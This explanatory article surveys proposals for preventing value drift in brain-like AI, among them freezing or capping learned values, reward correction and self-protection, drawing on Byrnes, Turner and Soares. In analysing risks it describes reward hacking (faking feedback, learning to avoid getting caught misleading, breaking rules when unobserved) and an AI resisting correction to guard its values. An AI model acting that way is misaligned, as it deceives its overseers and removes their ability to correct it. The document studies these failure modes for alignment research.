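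Some readers thought that Byrnes underrated what an AI can learn. One guessed that Claude Opus 4, a language model released in 2025, would agree with Byrnes's considered moral judgements more closely than most people would. Another argued that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning, which a world-model can learn, and that instinct alone had let people live alongside slavery for most of history without objecting. Byrnes replied that language models get their good judgement mainly by imitating people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to do. He thinks people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. But he also told the second reader that his own way of thinking about the problem might have been slightly wrong.

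Drift and the breakdown of concepts can be hard to tell apart. Byrnes notes that people with strong feelings about a broad concept often redraw its boundaries to suit them. Someone who is sure that religion is good may say that a harmful religious practice isn't really religion. Similarly, an AI that liked both flourishing and computing power could avoid choosing between them by deciding that a world full of computers was a flourishing one. It would still appear to value flourishing while it pursued computing power.

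In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish "motivation drift", in which new things become attractive by association, from "representation drift", in which an agent's concepts change as it learns. Designers could prevent motivation drift by fixing the agent's goals and making it calculate afresh how each action would serve them. But then everything would depend on a few fixed goals, and representation drift could change what those goals mean.

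Herd and colleagues suggest that people cope with changing beliefs partly because value has spread. A Christian may start helping the poor to follow God's word and reach heaven. If they later lose their faith, they often keep helping the poor and find new reasons to do so. This is a hypothesis, and the person could have cared about the poor from the start out of compassion. If it is right, some of what looks like drift also protects people's values. Byrnes's AI would lack this protection at first because it would start with a single valued concept.

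Whether the AI later gained such protection would depend on which means it came to like. Suppose its concept of flourishing broke down after years of running hospitals and buying computers. It might keep curing patients if it had become attached to curing them, but it would keep buying computers if it had become attached to those.

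## Proposals to stop or limit the drift

An AI's values could stay near the anchor if its programmers restrict what the critic can learn, if rewards keep correcting the critic, if the critic learns only in suitable situations, or if the AI itself resists changing. Nobody has built a brain-like AI on which to test these ideas, so the case for each rests on argument, arithmetic and comparisons with people.

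### Freezing the critic

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers switching off one of the two kinds of learning he distinguishes in a brain-like AI. The first kind updates the world-model but not desires, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The second, which is TD learning or something similar, updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Programmers couldn't switch off the first kind, because an AI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done, but they could switch off the second by setting the critic's learning rate to zero.

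Freezing the critic prevents new attachments to means but makes existing ones permanent. In the example of the job, the money and the meal, suppose the programmers freeze the critic when money's learned value is 1, and money then stops buying meals. Its value stays at 1 forever, as it does in a learner that relies on its own guess. The only improvement is that the mistake can't spread: the value of a new job that pays in useless money would climb towards 0.9 in the learner that relies on its guess, but it stays at 0 in the frozen one.

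The result therefore depends on when the programmers freeze the critic. If they do it as soon as they have given flourishing its high value and set everything else to zero, the AI has to work out by planning why each chore is worth doing. If they wait a year, the AI has useful habits, but it also keeps whatever it was overrating when they froze the critic.

Byrnes thinks a frozen AI would lose more competence the more its work relies on habit, which needs new desires, rather than foresight, which doesn't. The AI could still learn that a bank had failed and foresee that a plan to withdraw money there wouldn't work. But it couldn't come to find the idea of that bank unappealing, so it would have to think of the failure each time it considered such a plan.

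One proposal is early stopping, an old machine learning technique. A model trained on noisy data tends to learn the simple pattern first and the noise later, so engineers stop the training in between. Similarly, an AI might learn what its programmers meant before it learns the loopholes in the reward function. Byrnes doubts this, because what programmers want isn't necessarily simpler than what they don't want. He sees no reason to think that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects an AI to learn the second one first, because people who catch it show their annoyance at once. The programmers would then preserve the wrong lesson however early they stopped.

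That argument applies to values an AI learns from reward. In the human-flourishing proposal, the designers set the anchor by hand, so they don't have to wait for the AI to learn it. The difficulty is that the AI still needs to learn which means are useful. Byrnes thinks it is more realistic to let the critic keep learning but limit what it can learn.

### Capping the other values

Byrnes would change the learning rule so that the desire for flourishing can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and the programmers cap everything else at 1. If the AI adds valences, money, influence and computing power total at most 3, so a plan to gather all three no longer beats a plan to help people. A plan would need eleven such means to outweigh flourishing. If the AI averages valences instead, any cap below 10 is enough to keep a plan to gather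 means from winning.

With a simple cap of 1, a means that deserves a valence of 9 and one that deserves 3 would both end up at 1, so the AI couldn't tell from their valences which was more useful. Designers could avoid this by letting the critic learn ordinary values and dividing all of them except the anchor's by ten before they affect any choice. The two means would then have valences of 0.9 and 0.3, which keeps them in the right order.

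A cap could also weaken motivation. Without one, the thought of recharging the battery might have a valence of 9, close to the 10 for the thought of people flourishing. With the cap, the thought of recharging has at most a tenth of the anchor's valence. The AI might then prefer contemplating flourishing to working for it, unless it kept the result in mind through every chore. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes lets means gain valence so that the AI doesn't have to do this, and a tight cap would partly undo that benefit.

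A cap reduces the harm a mistaken value can do, but it doesn't correct the mistake. A capped AI might keep tidying a useless to-do list when it had nothing better to do, but it would stop when it noticed a chance to help someone.

Freezing and capping both require a critic that programmers can find and edit separately. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in 2022 called "Just Retarget the Search". According to Byrnes, Wentworth expects beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure, while Byrnes expects them to be in two separate but connected structures. If Wentworth is right, programmers might have no separate list of desires to cap.

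### Letting reward correct the values

Designers could keep a reward function running so that experience continues to correct the AI's values, instead of restricting the critic. Byrnes describes this choice as a dilemma between two dangers, which he calls over-sculpting and under-sculpting.

In over-sculpting, reward keeps shaping the AI's desires until they fit the reward function too well, including its flaws. If the reward function counts positive feedback from people, the AI may learn to get that feedback by kidnapping their families. Blocking one such strategy doesn't remove the pressure to find another, and Byrnes compares the process to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". Designers can predict at least some of these strategies by reading the reward function and asking what would score well, although they may miss ones that depend on technology nobody has invented yet.

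With under-sculpting, the updates stop or become too weak, and the AI keeps whatever it learned early. Its values may then depend on the order of its training or even on the random numbers used to initialize it. Byrnes calls this the minor danger. The major one is that the AI's concepts are unclear, and their parts can conflict in new situations, as those of "human flourishing" might. He gives the example of an AI that values helping people on their own terms and considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by help and conflicts with the rest, and without further rewards, the AI gets no signal about which part matters.

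Byrnes reports mild agreement that failures from over-sculpting would be catastrophic. An AI that maximised happiness, for instance, might kill everyone and fill the galaxy with matter arranged to feel pleasure. Researchers disagree much more about under-sculpting, with predictions ranging from human extinction to a good future that could have been better. Byrnes leans towards the worse end but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

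A commenter objected that the two terms suggest a middle ground that avoids both problems, when an AI can have both at once. It might have learned to fake its feedback and still be attached to something from an early stage of training. Choosing a moderate learning rate wouldn't fix either problem.

Another commenter suggested treating the reward function as a starting point and then raising the AI as people raise children, by talking to it and teaching it. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function. He points out that identical twins have similar personalities even when different families in the same country raise them. An AI that keeps learning will also end up in the real world, where its programmers control very little of what it experiences.

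### Where drift towards means belongs

Drift towards means is mostly a problem of under-sculpting. If an AI's values matched its reward function exactly, it would value money only for the reward the money was going to bring, and would stop valuing it once it brought none. An AI that keeps pursuing useless money has values that reward has failed to correct.

When this drift happens, the learning rule may be running on the AI's own guesses. The drift is easy to mistake for over-sculpting because the rule is still running. When the AI's thoughts go back and forth between flourishing and a to-do list, each update moves its guess about the value of one towards its guess about the other, without adding any information about reward. The fewer updates come from reward, the closer together the two values settle. Designers would do better to switch off or slow down only the updates that come from guesses.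 Switching off all learning would stop the guesses from influencing each other, but it would also stop reward from correcting them.

More updating doesn't always help. If the reward function rewards a means, as it did for the Atari agent on the ladder, more updating makes the AI more attached to that means, so the problem is over-sculpting. More updating also doesn't help a critic that has too few features to value a means and its result correctly. In the 2023 proposal, a single edit gives flourishing its valence. No reward would restore that valence if it faded, so the designers would need a cap or a second edit.

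### Learning only when people are present

Some human feelings may already combine learning with protection against unlearning. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being, Omega, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to affect Earth, and will save 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. Each day the offer gets worse, until on the tenth day pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

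Byrnes compares this with an AI that breaks small rules in training and doesn't get caught. Each success is rewarding, so the AI learns that breaking rules is a good idea when no one notices, and it moves on to worse things. Byrnes doesn't learn the same lesson from Omega's button because merely thinking about the suffering aliens is unpleasant for him or, in his terms, triggers a negative reward.

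His hypothesis concerns how the brain learns to recognise other people. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When these circuits are active, another part of the brain learns to recognise the presence of a person. When they are inactive, that part stops learning but still responds to what it has learned to recognise, including thoughts about people who are far away. People therefore learn compassion when they are with others and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

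A similar rule might protect an AI's anchor. Suppose the AI's thoughts go back and forth between flourishing, which has a value of 1, and a to-do list, which has a value of 0. With ordinary learning at a rate of 0.1, ten round trips change the values to 0.54 and 0.42. If the programmers fix only the anchor, flourishing stays at 1 but the list rises to 0.65. If neither value can change until the AI observes a real outcome, they stay at 1 and 0, and the list gains value only when using it is followed by something good.

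The rule needs a reliable way to switch learning on. Flourishing is harder to recognise than a face or a voice, so programmers would have to build a detector for outcomes that matter, and the detector's mistakes would affect what the AI learned. The detector would also have to switch learning on after failures. If it did so only when people were visibly doing well, the AI would never learn from the times its money didn't help.

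The same mechanism can preserve a mistake. Byrnes connects it with "trapped priors", a term from a 2021 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. If the idea of a spider makes someone's heart race, the racing heart seems to confirm that spiders are frightening. Nothing in the brain registers that harmless garden spiders don't warrant this reaction. The fear may persist through thousands of encounters and fade only with carefully designed exposure therapy. A machine's fondness for money could persist in the same way if each pleasant thought of money served as evidence that money was good.

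Pausing updates therefore preserves whatever the AI has learned, good or bad. Byrnes partly withdrew his argument about compassion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He still thinks he described Omega's button correctly, but no longer thinks the pauses explain the kindness. He now attributes it to the reward function responding to the right thing, in this case his belief about whether the aliens are happy. He writes that pauses alone produce "things like phobias and risk aversion".

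A commenter on the 2025 essay thought that Byrnes had too high an opinion of people. The commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and thought that most people behave well largely because they depend on others and expect to get caught if they don't. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that such a motive is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

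It is also unclear how long a learned feeling can last between updates. The 2026 notes include a dialogue in which an optimist and a pessimist represent two sides of Byrnes's own thinking. The pessimist points out that people tend to start behaving strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, and suspects that to stay kind, people need occasional contact with others who might catch them misbehaving. The optimist replies that this need might depend on a setting that designers could change in an AI. If the pessimist is right, an AI that paused its learning about people for too long might slowly stop caring about them.

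### An AI that guards its own values

Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects cigarettes would change what he wants, and he judges that change by what he wants now. An AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its values. It would also have more direct methods than people do, such as lowering its learning rate or building a tool to inspect each update and undo the ones it disliked.

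An agent that cares about the distant future has a general reason to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes imagines someone partway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make them blissfully content with the world as it is. They would refuse, because they want the campaign to succeed and the drug would end their work on it. Byrnes considers this a very strong tendency but not an inevitable one, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades. A commenter doubted that this would reassure anyone about a far more intelligent AI, since people may accept such changes only because they don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

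*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, includes self-protection in a detailed story about building an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. This is a simpler aim than getting an AI to care about people, and Turner counts the outcome as a success even if the AI kills everyone along the way.

In the story, the programmers begin with a robot that already knows a lot about the world. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and other objects. They then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond at the end of each. A diamond is present at every reward, so the desire for diamonds grows strongest. Other desires grow too. Gaining power helps with many of the tasks, and the AI comes to want power for its own sake.

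Eventually the AI understands its own training. It notices that further updates might strengthen its desire for power at the expense of its desire for diamonds. It predicts that this shift would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects any plan that would allow it. It tests updates on isolated copies of itself, limits how strongly each desire can affect its decisions, and sets tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values shift. In the end it still has some desire for power and for winning games, but its desire for diamonds dominates.

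Turner says the details are invented and many will turn out to be wrong. The relevant claim is that an AI can keep its anchor in control after it comes to value some means for their own sake. This claim depends on the anchor being the AI's strongest desire when it first becomes able to manage its own learning.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, disputed the story in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Soares expected the training to produce many other goals, such as glittering things and stones cut in stylised ways, and saw no reason for the AI to settle on diamonds once it had reflected on all its goals. People who reflect on their desires don't always side with the strongest one. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Turner replied that an AI that chooses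 mostly by how many diamonds will result would not choose to become something that makes none.

A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that the desires most likely to survive reflection may be those most involved in thinking, such as a desire to do science or seek power. Other desires might seem like mere urges to be worked around, as the commenter's urge to eat ice cream does. If so, the means that help an AI think would be the most likely to replace the anchor. Another commenter proposed training the AI while it reflects and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds.

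Turner's story also requires early values to persist through a lot of later training. A commenter on the diamond essay thought they might not in very large neural networks, where each update changes the network only slightly and the order of training may matter less. The commenter acknowledged that larger networks usually train on more data, which might cancel this effect, but found the overall claim "too good to be true". Turner replied that this doesn't make it false, and that some people's values seem to persist in this way.

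Self-protection preserves bad values just as well as good ones. An AI that had come to care most about computing power would resist correction for the same reason that Turner's AI resists losing its love of diamonds. Timing is therefore critical, because the AI has no such defence between when designers set the anchor and when it understands its own learning. If its values drift then, it will later defend the drifted values.

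Some protection against drift may start before a person understands how their values change, when they notice that one thing they want gets in the way of another. *peligrietzer's Shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying maths. The experience is rewarding, which should strengthen the habit, but it also teaches the person that the drug has consequences they don't want. Their existing wish to study maths then turns them against taking it again.

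That works for ketamine because the conflict is obvious. Drift towards means is harder to notice, since money and to-do lists usually help the anchor while the AI is becoming attached to them. The conflict appears only later, when they stop helping or the AI already has enough. The drift can also be too gradual to trigger a tripwire. If a tripwire compared each day's values with the previous day's and reacted only to changes of more than 1%, it would miss an anchor that lost 0.5% of its value a day, which would halve the anchor's value in about 139 days. Comparing each day's values with a saved copy of the originals would catch this, though the AI or its programmers would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

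In the 2026 notes, Byrnes's pessimist raises a similar worry about an AI that wants to maximise pleasure but also to respect social norms. The AI might nudge the norms a little at a time until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AI that cared about norms would see the pattern and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that such gradual change could happen but isn't inevitable.

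Whether an agent protects a value from change also depends on what the value is about. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes walking to work through a passage that smells bad. Disliking the smell gives the walker no reason to reject a plan to wear a mask, even though the mask would stop the dislike from ever affecting the choice of route again, whereas a wish never to walk through such places would give a reason. An anchor that only made thoughts of flourishing pleasant might likewise give an AI no reason to protect it. To protect the anchor, the AI would have to imagine its future self caring less about people, picture what would then happen to them, and find that unappealing.

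### The two dilemmas of 2026

Byrnes returned to the conflict between updating and stopping in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he divides it into two related dilemmas. The first, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns an AI's immediate sense that something is good or bad, honest or dishonest, which it learns from a system that supplies the right answers. If the AI keeps learning from that system, new technology will eventually lead to situations where the system's answers differ from what its designers intended. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone tries hard to maximise it. If the AI stops learning from the system, the reactions it has already learned will lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world continues to change.

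The second is the "value drift dilemma", which is broader than drift towards means because it covers any change in values, including moral progress. If designers don't lock in certain values, such as the view that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do lock them in, they rule out moral growth and build an AI that may break when the world changes.

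Byrnes finds both sides of both dilemmas unacceptable. He describes rejecting one approach because of one side, then another because of the other side, until he starts to feel that no solution exists. He calls this reasoning dumb, because both dilemmas also apply to the future of human values and would exist even if brain-like AI were impossible. He therefore thinks he has to become more willing to accept one side or the other.

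His tentative answer has three parts. The first is to delay the problem. He would start with an AI that he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would help people work out what to do about AI and tell them when they are wrong. It could do this before anyone used it to transform the world. The delay is only partial, because an AI could overturn its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy. Byrnes cites the researcher Wei Dai's view that even losing faith in God is a mild change of this kind, since it leaves the self, other people and ordinary matter in place. Discovering that everything is made of particles is a much larger change.

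The second part is that designers who have to choose between updating values and locking them in should mostly keep updating, as human societies already do. The third is to trust the AI to use its own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

Continuing to update the AI's values can correct drift towards means, provided that the updates come from real outcomes. An AI that is updated each time its money fails to get it anything can stop valuing money. But the third part of the answer still allows locking in values and leaves the AI to decide which ones, so it depends on the AI having the right values when it decides, as Turner's story does.

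One commenter on the 2025 essay could think of only one general solution for truly unfamiliar situations, which was to freeze both an AI's values and the concepts they refer to. This would keep the meaning of "flourishing" fixed, but it would also stop the AI from revising its understanding of the world, which Byrnes rules out from the start.

A commenter on the 2026 notes proposed a middle course between locking an AI's values in and leaving them open to change. The AI would predict where a series of changes to itself was heading and refuse them if the result was, for example, torture. It would also need decent values to begin with and some commitment to defer to human feedback. The commenter thought it would be difficult to keep the AI from defending arbitrary quirks in the same way. If the AI had been attached to computing power for years, it might see that attachment as a value worth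 defending.
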